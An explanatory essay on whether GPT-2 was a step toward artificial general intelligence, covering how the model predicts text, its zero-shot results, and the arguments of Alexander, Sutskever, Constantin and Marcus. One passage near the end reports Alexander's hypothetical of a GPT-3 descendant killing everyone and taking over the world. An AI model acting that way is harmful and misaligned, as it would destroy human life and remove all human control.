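# Was GPT-2 a step toward artificial general intelligence? How to judge claims of partial progress

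## What was GPT-2, and what could it mean to call it a step toward AGI?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts text, which the company OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI trained it only to predict what comes next in passages from the web. After a few tries, it could write a page of passable prose on a familiar subject. It also made rough attempts at translating and answering questions, although nobody had trained it to do either. Within days, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared it to a dreaming brain in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. He later called it a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replied that GPT-2 did not understand the text it produced.

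Some of that disagreement is about GPT-2 itself, and some is about the word "step", which can mean at least three different things. Telling these meanings apart requires knowing a little about what GPT-2 does and how well it performed.

### How GPT-2 produces text

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the technical paper on the model, that common words get their own tokens while rare words are split into smaller pieces, so the model can handle any string, including typing errors.

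Given some text, GPT-2 computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where blue, green and clear are likely continuations and refrigerator is not. To write something longer, GPT-2 picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the result. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an essay. GPT-2 does not always pick the most probable token, because the output looks more natural when it includes some less likely words (Sanderson and Sun, 2024, *Large Language Models explained briefly*). For its published samples, OpenAI had GPT-2 draw at random from the 40 most probable tokens each time.

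A person wrote the first two sentences of the best-known sample, about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a news story that quoted a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz several times. In the story, the unicorns are named after their distinctive horn, but the next sentence says they have four horns. Radford and colleagues had picked this sample out of ten.

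The network that computes the probabilities is a transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In the full-sized GPT-2, it turns each token into a list of 1,600 numbers and passes the lists through 48 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "bank" change if "river" appears nearby. A second operation then works on each list separately and adds patterns and facts that the network picked up in training. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position give the probabilities for the next token.

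*Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, by Lee and Trott, describes a prediction that the research group Redwood Research traced inside GPT-2. The prompt was a sentence about Mary and John going to a store. It named John a second time as the one giving someone a drink, and stopped just before the name of the person receiving it. GPT-2 filled in "Mary". Nine attention components did most of the visible computation. Two marked the second "John" as a repeat, four used that mark to block "John" from being copied, and three copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

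What each layer does depends on the model's parameters, 1.5 billion adjustable numbers that start out random. An algorithm sets them during training, without anyone entering rules of grammar or facts about the world. It compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts all the parameters to make that token slightly more probable.

The training text, called WebText, was 40 gigabytes taken from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI chose pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and that other users had rated well enough, so it could use existing human judgments to filter the web for quality. At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need about fifty years to read it all. The variety of the text mattered as much as the amount. Radford and colleagues suspected that the web is full of tasks that people demonstrate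 without meaning to, such as translation, when someone writes a foreign phrase with its meaning beside it. They reasoned that a model that became good enough at predicting text would begin to perform such tasks, because doing so helps it to predict.

Training GPT-2 was a small job by present standards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that it took a week of computing and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, he could train a model in about three hours, for $73, that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

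### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of a language model's predictions is its loss, the average error per token. Suppose a text begins "The cat" and continues "sat on the mat", and suppose the model gave those four tokens, as each came up, probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8. Take the logarithm of each to base 2 and drop the minus sign. The results are 3, 1, 1 and 3, which one can think of as four amounts of surprise. Their average, 2, is the loss. In symbols, for a text of N tokens:

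loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so here it is 4. The teaching notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* interpret this as a branching factor, meaning that on average the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given "sat" and "mat" a probability of 1/4 each, for a loss of 1.5 and a perplexity of about 2.8. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257, and one that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. No model can reach 1 on ordinary text, because people do not write predictably enough, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach.

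Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on eight standard collections of text without training it on any of them, and it beat the existing record on seven. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage and a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to do it, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives human perplexity on the same test as about 1 to 2. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where GPT-2's perplexity was 42, against a record of 21.8. The sentences in that collection are shuffled, which removes the long-range connections that GPT-2 could use in the others.

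There is little reason to want low perplexity for its own sake. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay that argues for perplexity as a common measure, the company's chief scientist concedes that it does not directly correspond to any task people care about. In 2019, the more striking evidence about GPT-2 came from its performance on tasks.

### How GPT-2 did on tasks it had not trained for

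In 2019, the usual way to build a system for a task such as answering questions was to collect thousands of questions with correct answers and train on them. Radford and colleagues called the resulting systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". They tested GPT-2 without changing its parameters, writing the input text so that its most natural continuation would be the answer. Researchers call this a zero-shot test.

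CoQA, a set of passages with conversations about them, tested **reading comprehension**. GPT-2 received the passage, the conversation so far, and then "A:", and whatever it wrote next counted as its answer. It scored 55 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with people's answers. That equaled or beat three of four comparison systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. People score 89, and the best specialized system was close to that. Some of GPT-2's success came from simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. After a passage on the 2008 Olympic torch relay, GPT-2 was asked whether the torch party had climbed any mountains. It answered "Everest", while most people had answered yes.

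The **summarization** test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The prompt was the article followed by "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" that often precedes a summary. The researchers kept the first three sentences GPT-2 produced. These averaged 21.4 on a measure of the words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Three random sentences from the article averaged 21.0, and its first three sentences averaged 31.6, so GPT-2 was close to worthless as a summarizer. It also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. But without "TL;DR:" its score dropped to 15.0, so a common internet abbreviation had shifted the model's behavior toward the task.

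GPT-2 did worse on **factual questions**. The researchers showed it a few sample questions and answers before each new question to indicate that they wanted short replies, and it got 4.1 percent exactly right. Systems that could search for documents got 30 to 50 percent. Radford, taking the same test without looking anything up, got 14 out of 100. The smallest of the team's four models, with 117 million parameters, did no better than the 1 percent achieved by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. GPT-2 was right much more often when it was most confident, getting 63 percent correct on the 1 percent of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability. It correctly named Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, but it also gave a 52 percent probability to the wrong answer that Montana's western neighbor is Montana.

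Translation drew the most notice, which the scores alone do not explain. The prompt was a list of pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", ending with a new English sentence and an equals sign. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of agreement with human translations, which is slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French into English it scored 11.5, ahead of several earlier systems that had learned without matched pairs of sentences, but far behind the best of that type at 33.5. One French passage was about a man whose free hernia operation would let him work again. In GPT-2's translation, the man had been promised an "operation gratuity" that would not let him travel.

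It was surprising that GPT-2 could translate French at all, because nobody had set out to build a translator and OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector later found only 10 megabytes of French in the dataset, about one part in 4,000 of the whole and some 500 times less than earlier work on translation without matched pairs had used. Most of it seems to have been French inside English pages, sometimes with the English right beside it, as when a speaker in one article remarks that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". GPT-2 learned enough from this text to sometimes get the gist of a French sentence, and it already wrote English well, so it translated much better into English than into French.

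Wholesale copying from the training data, WebText, does not account for GPT-2's results. Radford and colleagues searched WebText for eight-token sequences from the standard language-modeling tests and found 3.2 percent of them on average, a smaller overlap than those tests have with their own training sets. GPT-2's writing also repeated WebText less often than new articles by people did, though it could recite the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in the data. Whether GPT-2 was recombining smaller pieces without understanding them is a harder question, and we can't tell by counting repeated sequences.

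OpenAI did not oversell GPT-2. Its announcement said that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and produced reasonable samples only about half the time, even on subjects that the web covers heavily. The paper describes the zero-shot performance as "far from use-able" in practice. Its stated goal was to build systems that can do many tasks without a hand-made dataset for each. That goal is much less ambitious than AGI but points in the same direction, which is why people brought up AGI when discussing a program that could barely summarize a news story.

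### What people mean by AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came into common use in the early 2000s, according to the engineering society IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence*. It distinguished the old ambition of building a general thinking machine from the applied machine learning that dominated the field. Most definitions require something like the breadth of human cognitive ability. They differ on whether the machine needs a body, whether it must learn from as few examples as a person does, and whether the real test is if it can replace people in paid work, and there is no agreed test. *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), reports that AI researchers disagree even about whether the term has a coherent meaning.

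Some have tried to define AGI more precisely by using grades. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a scale from a Google DeepMind team that runs from "No AI" to "Superhuman". Others think the vagueness is harmful. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer quoted in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, argues that a goal this poorly defined has no roadmap and no reliable way to tell when it has been reached. If he is right, anyone who calls something a step toward AGI needs to explain what the step consists of.

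### Three claims inside the word "step"

Someone who calls GPT-2 a step toward AGI may mean one of three things. The same-kind claim is that GPT-2 did a weaker version of what human thought does. The ancestry claim is that AGI, when somebody builds it, will use a method descended from GPT-2's. The distance claim is that GPT-2 removed a meaningful share of the work that lay between earlier AI and AGI. People treat these as one claim because all three are often true of the steps toward familiar inventions. But one can be true without the others, and the history of the airplane has an example of each. The goal in that history is a powered machine that carries a pilot under control, which Wilbur and Orville Wright achieved in 1903.

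A flying squirrel does a weaker version of what the Wrights' machine did. It stretches out a surface and gets lift from the air for a few seconds, so the same-kind claim is true of the squirrel. But no airplane design came from squirrels, and their gliding didn't save inventors any work.

Nikolaus Otto's gas engine of 1876 is an example of ancestry. The engine in the Wrights' airplane ran on the four-stroke cycle that Otto had made practical. But an ancestor may contribute only one component of what comes later. Otto's own engine was a stationary factory machine that did not fly at all, and it was far too heavy for its power. The wings, the steering and a light enough motor all still had to be worked out. A working engine is arguably part of the way to flight, but anyone who announced in 1876 that human flight was now much closer would have had poor grounds for the claim.

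Something can shorten the distance to a goal without being an early version of it. In 1901 the Wrights built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end, and used it to measure the lift of small model wings. The measurements removed a real share of the remaining work by sparing them a great deal of trial and error with full-sized gliders, even though the tunnel itself could not fly and airplanes are not improved versions of it.

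The three claims about GPT-2 call for different evidence. The same-kind claim is about what goes on inside the model and inside people. Test scores can't settle it, because a weaker version of the same thing would be expected to score badly, and a machine can score well without working the way people do, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. The ancestry claim was a prediction in 2019, and only the record of what researchers built afterwards can confirm it.

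The distance claim depends the most on how AGI is defined. If AGI must have a body and act in the physical world, a program that continues text did little of the work. If it must learn from as little experience as a person does, GPT-2 looks like poor progress, because it scored 4 percent on a quiz after training on as much text as a person could read in fifty years without stopping. If AGI means one system that takes on many tasks when someone describes or demonstrates them in words, GPT-2 had made a start on something that the specialized systems of its day could not do at all. Even then, we can't call it a large share of the way without estimating how much was left, and in February 2019 nobody had a good way to do that.

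## Why did some people call GPT-2 a step, though not AGI?

Alexander's case was mostly about what GPT-2 does, and only a little about what anyone might build from it. He defended the same-kind claim, that GPT-2 writes the way people do, though far less well. He made the argument in two posts in February 2019 and added to it in 2022, in a dispute with Marcus. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, argued instead that a program can predict text well only by coming to understand what the text is about. His argument does not depend on any likeness to the brain.

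### The battle scene and the dream

Alexander's best example in his first post on Slate Star Codex was a piece of fan fiction. The prompt was one sentence in which Legolas and Gimli, an elf and a dwarf from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, attack some orcs. GPT-2 continued the story for several paragraphs. It added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, none of which appear in the prompt, and followed the conventions of the genre: the heroes win, then make speeches about never forgetting the day. But the details are inconsistent. Gimli calls someone else "dwarf", though he is the only dwarf there, and he is in the middle of the battle but has not taken part in it. Frodo then wakes up in Rivendell, and there are two Rings.

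Alexander thought that dreams go this way too, and that the likeness had a cause. He relied on a theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and forms concepts because they help it predict. Someone with the concept of a bird can predict that a chirping noise will come with wings. Language works the same way. Most people fill in the end of "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" before they have consciously thought about it. In his account, people also write as GPT-2 does, by predicting one word after another. While a person is awake, sensory input keeps correcting the brain's predictions. According to the researchers Hobson, Hong and Friston, the same predictive model runs in dreams without that correction. GPT-2 likewise continues a prompt with nothing outside the text to check it.

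Alexander saw that this does not explain why dreams are so strange. Nobody ever meets an Aragorn who is also their high-school math teacher, so a brain that produces such a scene is predicting terribly. He considered two technical explanations, one from neuroscience and one from machine learning, but admitted that he did not fully understand either. His third explanation was that weak predictors make this kind of mistake. Keeping track of who is present and what has already happened may be the hardest part of predicting a story, and so the first part a weak predictor gets wrong. A sleeping brain might run at "5% capacity" and predict about as well as the best AI of 2019. That figure was not a measurement, but the idea implies that GPT-2 is a weaker version of a human mind.

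Dreamlike output is weak evidence that GPT-2 shares a process with the brain. Any method that gets neighboring words right but doesn't keep distant ones consistent will produce drifting stories with vanishing characters, even if it has nothing in common with a brain. GPT-2's bad writing is also an unreliable sign of weakness. In another of Alexander's samples, the prompt asked for a "homework assignment" on the causes of the Civil War, and the result reads like a student padding an essay to length. A perfect predictor might also write a mediocre essay there, because mediocre essays usually follow such words. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, argues more generally that much of a language model's task is to predict which mistakes a given writer would make and reproduce them.

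### The series of plagiarists

A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was still a brute-force pattern matcher that recombined text from the internet. Alexander replied in his second post, which opens an episode of the SSC Podcast (2019), that the same is true of everyone.

Alexander described a series of plagiarists, each more careful than the last. The most careless copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" word for word. A more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo". Another rearranges the sentence to start with "In cells". The most careful keeps only the concept and understands it well enough to put it in any words, which nobody calls plagiarism. In Alexander's account, GPT-2 had reduced a huge number of battle scenes to the concept of a battle scene and built a new one from that. He argued that people do this too, but that their more powerful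 brains blend the material more finely.

Together, the two posts make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain is largely a machine for predicting what comes next, and it forms concepts because they improve its predictions.
2. GPT-2 is also a machine for predicting what comes next, and it formed concepts, such as that of a fantasy battle, for the same reason.
3. People speak, write and dream by running their predictions forward, which is how GPT-2 writes.
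4. GPT-2's mistakes are like those of a human brain that is predicting badly, as in sleep.
5. So GPT-2 does what people do, only less well. The difference is one of degree and not of kind.

Nothing in this list implies that GPT-2 had come far, and Alexander thought it was much inferior to a person. Calling it a step toward AGI also means predicting that people could strengthen the same process until it reached human level.

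The plagiarist example makes Alexander's conclusion look easier to reach than it is. The plagiarists form a smooth series only if we compare their sentences rather than how they produce them. A program with a thesaurus can swap "powerhouse" for "dynamo", and one with some grammar rules can turn the sentence around, but nobody would arrive at the concept of a mitochondrion by improving the thesaurus. Alexander's argument requires that GPT-2 wrote its battle the way the last plagiarist writes. Gandalf's arrival takes more than a thesaurus, but a table of which names tend to appear together would be enough.

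### What Alexander added in 2022

By 2022 OpenAI had released GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Marcus had already criticized Alexander's view in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. He now argued that GPT-3 still had no world model, meaning no internal representation of things and how they change. Alexander replied on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people have world models only in a loose sense. He said they have messy habits of thought that approximate orderly reasoning when all goes well. If so, a pattern matcher doesn't need a separate part for world-modeling, because enough pattern-matching becomes world-modeling.

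He put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but five-year-olds have all the parts of the brain that adults have, so failing such questions does not show that a whole mental faculty is missing.

Alexander also drew on the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what color the bears there were. The peasant said he had seen only black bears and would not talk about what he had not seen. In another exchange, Luria said that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B is in Germany. The answer was that B should have camels if it was a large city. Alexander concluded that people build formal logic out of something more basic if their culture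 teaches abstract thought and they are awake and concentrating. He took that more basic thing to be predictive pattern-matching.

The interviews are decent evidence that people have to learn formal logic, but poor evidence that prediction underlies it. The peasant who would not guess about the bears added that he would believe a man of 60 or 80 who had seen a white one there. That is a sensible rule about whose word to trust, and close to the opposite of GPT-2's tendency to produce whatever sounds likely.

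Alexander's other two arguments come from biology. First, when one part of the brain dies, another can usually take over its work. Literate people also use much the same brain area for reading, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it. He inferred that brain regions start out fairly similar and come to differ through training, so a general learner might develop the ability to model the world without a special organ for it. Second, only about 5 million years separate chimpanzees from humans, which he thought was long enough for evolution to enlarge the brain but not to produce a fundamentally new design.

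Both points make it more plausible that size and training can produce new abilities, but they don't show that GPT-2 was a good thing to enlarge. The brains that evolution enlarged belonged to animals that could already climb, find food and keep track of their companions, and GPT-2 could do none of this. Alexander conceded that much of the brain is hard-coded and put his own confidence at "close to 50-50", but he objected that Marcus seemed to have ruled the possibility out. He gave what he called an irresponsible estimate that the brain has 100 trillion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as GPT-2, and he did not see how the failures of such a small model could show what a larger version would do.

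### From prediction to understanding

Sutskever's argument is easiest to follow by way of loss. Here are three sentences without their last words:

- Yesterday we crossed one bridge, and today we crossed three more ...
- The capital of Australia is ...
- Ben finished ahead of Anna, Carl finished behind Dora, and Dora finished behind Anna, so last place went to ...

The missing words are "bridges", "Canberra" and "Carl". Grammar is enough to choose "bridges" over "bridge", because "three" needs a plural. Grammar can narrow the second word down to a place name, but choosing Canberra over the more famous Sydney requires knowing which city is the capital of Australia. The race is invented, so no stored fact helps, and one has to work out the order of the runners.

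A model that has learned only which words tend to appear together might give "bridges" a probability of 1/2, "Canberra" 1/8, and "Carl" 1/4, the same as each of the other runners. The surprise is then 1, 3 and 2 bits, so the average loss on these three words is 2 bits. The table shows how the loss falls as the model learns more, with probabilities close to 1 rounded up to 1.

| What the model has learned | "bridges" | "Canberra" | "Carl" | Average loss |
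|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which words go together | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2.0 bits |
| Grammar as well | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1.7 bits |
| Facts as well | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.7 bits |
| Inference as well | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

Training favors any change that lowers the loss, so once a model has learned what it can from word association and grammar, it has to learn something else to improve further. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2020 interview that covered GPT-2, Sutskever said that a large enough model runs out of syntax to learn and starts to learn meaning. His evidence came from an earlier experiment in which OpenAI trained networks to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. When the researchers increased the network from 500 cells to 4,000, one cell began to track whether the reviewer was happy with the product. Sutskever claimed only "partial semantic understanding" for such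 models, which seems about right, since counting words like "great" and "broken" would also often distinguish happy customers from unhappy ones.

In 2023 Sutskever gave a more demanding example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which Alan Thompson published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). When a detective is about to name the criminal on the last page of a novel, a reader has to have followed the clues to predict the next word well. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that learns to predict it accurately also learns about whatever produced it. He said that even networks trained only on text can tell that red is more like orange than like blue. He granted that seeing colors teaches this much faster, but thought that enough text could make up for a good deal of missing experience.

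*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern began in 2020, gives rough losses for the stages, in bits per character. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8, while people score about 0.7. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning associations between words, such as that "Washington" often appears near "Jefferson", lowers it below 3. At around 2, the model's sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2, a few in a row can sound human.

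The later gains are tiny, even when they remove mistakes any reader would notice. One of Gwern's examples is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Always getting that pronoun right, instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering for ten sentences that a character is dead saves far less. Gwern claims that what we think of as intelligence lies mostly in these last small gains, and asks on what grounds anyone could deny that a model understood if it could predict every text as well as a person can.

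*And Yet It Understands*, an essay on the same question, argues that the model could not simply have memorized everything, because a table with a response for every possible conversation would not fit in the universe, while GPT-3 takes up 800 gigabytes. It maintains that only general intelligence could compress the table that far. This is a fair argument about a machine that can hold any conversation, which GPT-2 could not do. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-2 takes up about 6 gigabytes, compared with 40 for its training text, and ordinary file-compression software can shrink English text to a third of its size or less without understanding it.

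### What perfect prediction proves about GPT-2

GPT-2 was far from perfect prediction. On LAMBADA its perplexity was 8.6, compared with 1 or 2 for people. Even if predicting as well as people do requires understanding, that doesn't show how much GPT-2 understood, or whether anyone can build a model that predicts that well.

Gwern had found the argument "logically impeccable" but never convincing, because computer scientists know of many methods that would produce intelligence in theory but would need impossibly large computers in practice. Predicting text might have been another such method. It might have required more text than exists, or the models might have kept learning surface facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern was later convinced by what GPT-3 could do, but nobody had run that experiment when Alexander was writing.

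nost accepts that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, since it would have to write advanced mathematics textbooks and imitate economists arguing with one another. nost also accepts that more data and computing power would keep lowering the loss, perhaps all the way to the limit. The disagreement is about how much intelligence each affordable improvement buys. If a model becomes noticeably smarter with ten times the computing power, the argument matters in practice. If that takes an increase by a factor of 1 followed by a hundred zeros, or if most of the valuable abilities are in a final sliver of loss too small to measure, the argument is true and useless.

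The race puzzle shows how a model can lower its loss without understanding. In any puzzle of that form, last place goes to the runner whose name appears only once, on the losing side of a comparison. A model that learned this trick would give "Carl" a probability near 1 without working out the order of the runners. The trick fails if the puzzle also mentions that Carl finished behind Anna, because Carl's name then appears twice, though a person could still solve it easily. Training will replace the trick with something better only if such failures are common enough to noticeably affect the loss. If one token in a thousand depended on an inference that lowered the loss on that token by 2 bits, getting every such inference right would lower the average loss by only 0.002 bits.

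Gwern agrees that networks are "lazy" in this way but expects general methods to replace the tricks as the data grow. Memorizing some sums is easier than learning to add, but no model can memorize every sum on the web, so at some point the most efficient way to predict arithmetic is to do it. An experiment by Nanda and colleagues, described in the essay *Against LLM Reductionism*, supports this. They trained a tiny transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The network first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. After a long delay, it suddenly became almost perfect on new ones too, and the researchers found that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle.

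So a network can go from memorizing to using a general method. But this one was trained only on addition, while GPT-2 had to use its parameters for the many subjects people write about. Gwern suspected that GPT-2 was too small, or had trained too little, to learn general ways of learning a new task from examples.

### Does the same training signal produce the same mechanism?

Even if GPT-2 understood a little, it might not have understood in the way people do. Alexander thought that brains and GPT-2 both learn by predicting, and he inferred that where they do similar things, they do them in similar ways. *Against LLM Reductionism* gives reasons to distrust that inference, although it mainly argues against people who dismiss language models as mere autocomplete. Training reinforces whatever improves a model's predictions, so knowing that a model was trained to predict doesn't tell us how it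 does so. Evolution, for example, selected people for having children, but it also gave them a desire for prestige.

The essay describes a thought experiment in which a hundred thousand chimpanzees live in isolation and have to guess the next words of texts from the internet. The best 1 percent reproduce, and this goes on for a trillion years. At first the winners might be the chimpanzees born with a tendency to choose "the". Later generations might inherit a feel for syntax, and eventually something that works just like knowledge and reasoning. They would predict human writing superbly, but no one could tell from their scores whether they thought like the people who wrote it. The author suspects that real language models are much stranger inside than human minds.

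The training signals are not very similar, either. A brain also predicts sights, sounds and the results of its own movements, and Alexander admitted that it does more than predict. People also learn from far fewer words. Sutskever estimates that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and GPT-2's training text contained nearly seven times as many. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. If GPT-2 needed more examples only because it was a weaker version of the human process, this gap should have been closing by 2025, when models were far more powerful.

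Sutskever never thought next-token prediction would be enough by itself. In 2020 he expected AGI to take deep learning "plus some ideas", including self-play, in which systems improve by competing against each other. In 2023 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the existing approach would go very far but was probably not quite the form AGI would take. His view is a version of the ancestry claim, and it could be true even if GPT-2 and people have little in common.

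Alexander made a similar fallback argument in 2022. He wrote that if a descendant of GPT-3 killed everyone and took over the world, it would still have won, even if alien archaeologists later established that it was only matching patterns in what it had read about Caesar and Alexander the Great. He pointed out that Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. Instead we got Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers. The example shows that a machine can be formidable without thinking as people do, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to call GPT-2 a step toward AGI, because Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and brought general intelligence hardly any closer.

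## What did critics say GPT-2 lacked?

GPT-2's best-known critics didn't deny that it wrote well. They argued that writing well required much less understanding than people had assumed, so fluent text was no longer good evidence that its author understood anything. They were largely right about this in GPT-2's case. Several also drew conclusions about what larger programs of the same type could ever do, and those conclusions have held up much worse.

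### Samples that pass at a glance

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, the blogger Sarah Constantin writes that she noticed nothing wrong with OpenAI's published samples when she skimmed them. The unicorn story read like a science press release and the Civil War essay like a C student's paper. When she read carefully, the samples stopped making sense. In the battle scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a story about bringing John F. Kennedy back to life, scientists reconstruct his brain using a sample from his upper chest.

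Some people she knew could find no mistakes even when they tried. Her own success depended on whether the subject interested her. A sample about Spanish history seemed obviously absurd to her, while one about video games, which bore her, seemed fine. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince a judge that it is human, as long as the judge wasn't concentrating.

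Constantin connected this with an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. In *Better Babblers*, Hanson treats writing as drawing on different orders of correlation between words. The lowest order is how common each word is, and the next is which words tend to follow which. A program can easily learn the low orders from a lot of text, but an expert's knowledge of a subject produces correlations of a very high order, which simple statistics can't capture. Hanson calls talk that relies on the low orders "babbling". After eighteen years of grading essays, he thought that the typical student mostly learned to babble, and usually got a question wrong if the answer that sounded right differed from the one that followed from the theory.

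If people can write respectable prose without thinking about it, then GPT-2's prose is poor evidence of thought, which weakens Alexander's case. But GPT-2 would then be doing something that people really do, at least when they aren't paying attention, which strengthens it. Constantin suspected that machine learning could already match effortless pattern recognition but mostly couldn't reason deliberately. On her view, GPT-2 resembled one part of human thinking, whereas Alexander saw a weaker version of the whole.

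GPT-2 was not literally babbling, however. A table of every possible pair of tokens in its vocabulary would have 2.5 billion entries, and a table of every triple would have 127 trillion, more than ten thousand times the number of words in its training text. GPT-2 could keep track of a topic over hundreds of tokens, so it must have found regularities that also covered combinations it had never seen. Marcus wanted to know how deep those regularities went.

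### Marcus's questions

In his January 2020 article for The Gradient, Marcus used GPT-2 to test an old philosophical dispute. Nativists, among whom he counts Kant, Chomsky and himself, hold that a mind needs some structure from the start, such as a grammar or basic concepts of space, time and objects. Empiricists following John Locke hold that experience can supply nearly everything. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or concept of an object, and it had an enormous amount of text to learn from. Marcus thought this made it about as fair a test of Locke's view as possible.

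Marcus acknowledged that GPT-2's sentences were almost always grammatical and that it usually stuck to the topic and characters in the prompt. It handled typing errors well and often correctly identified the moon blocking the sun as an eclipse. Given "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it continued with "Greek", and it did equally well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus found this astonishing because nobody had given GPT-2 a list of cities and their languages.

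He then tested whether GPT-2 could keep track of a situation. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a prompt put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave 24. It also did badly at naming the language spoken by someone from a less famous place. It got only one of five places right, Figueres in Spain, and gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. It failed at simple deductions too. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there, it produced the conclusion that Peter had not known until that night that Susan was a ghost. Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it produced the conclusion that A is bigger than B, which only repeats the first premise.

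Marcus saw a pattern in these mistakes. GPT-2 could predict what type of word should come next, but often not the correct word. It completed "the total number is" with a number and "the language the man most likely speaks is" with a language. But for a man from Delphi, which the prompt placed in Greece, the language was Greek on one run, Latin on the next and Coptic Arabic on another.

GPT-2's answers changed partly because it sampled them at random, so a model that gave "Greek" a probability of 60 percent would still be wrong two times out of five. Comparing the probabilities directly would have been a better test than looking at a few samples. Still, anyone who had followed the prompt would be nearly certain of "Greek", and a model that often produced something else had not followed it well.

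Marcus also reported that GPT-2 got about 20.6 percent on a pilot benchmark he had presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2019. In his article, he doesn't describe the questions or say what score guessing would get, so the number adds little to the examples.

### Prediction and interpretation

Sutskever had told The New Yorker that perfectly predicting the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied in an article that "prediction does not equal understanding". He agreed that people predict as they read, and that they process "blue" faster after "the sky is" because they expect it. But he thought that comprehension consists of interpretation, working out what has happened, to whom and why. Shakespeare's audience understood his comparison of someone to a summer's day even though it probably surprised them a little.

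Sutskever had claimed that nobody could predict everything without understanding. The Shakespeare example doesn't refute this, because it shows only that people can understand a sentence they did not predict. The trophy example doesn't refute it either. In real text, a passage about two trophies and one more is much likelier to continue with "three" than with "five", so GPT-2 had failed at prediction as well as at interpretation. Its mistakes show that it was a weak predictor wherever the next word depended on tracking a situation, but not that a stronger predictor would make the same mistakes.

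Marcus also compared GPT-2 with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist by matching keywords. If the user mentioned a wife, the word triggered a question about relationships. Marcus claimed that GPT-2 understood relationships no better than ELIZA did and merely had a larger database.

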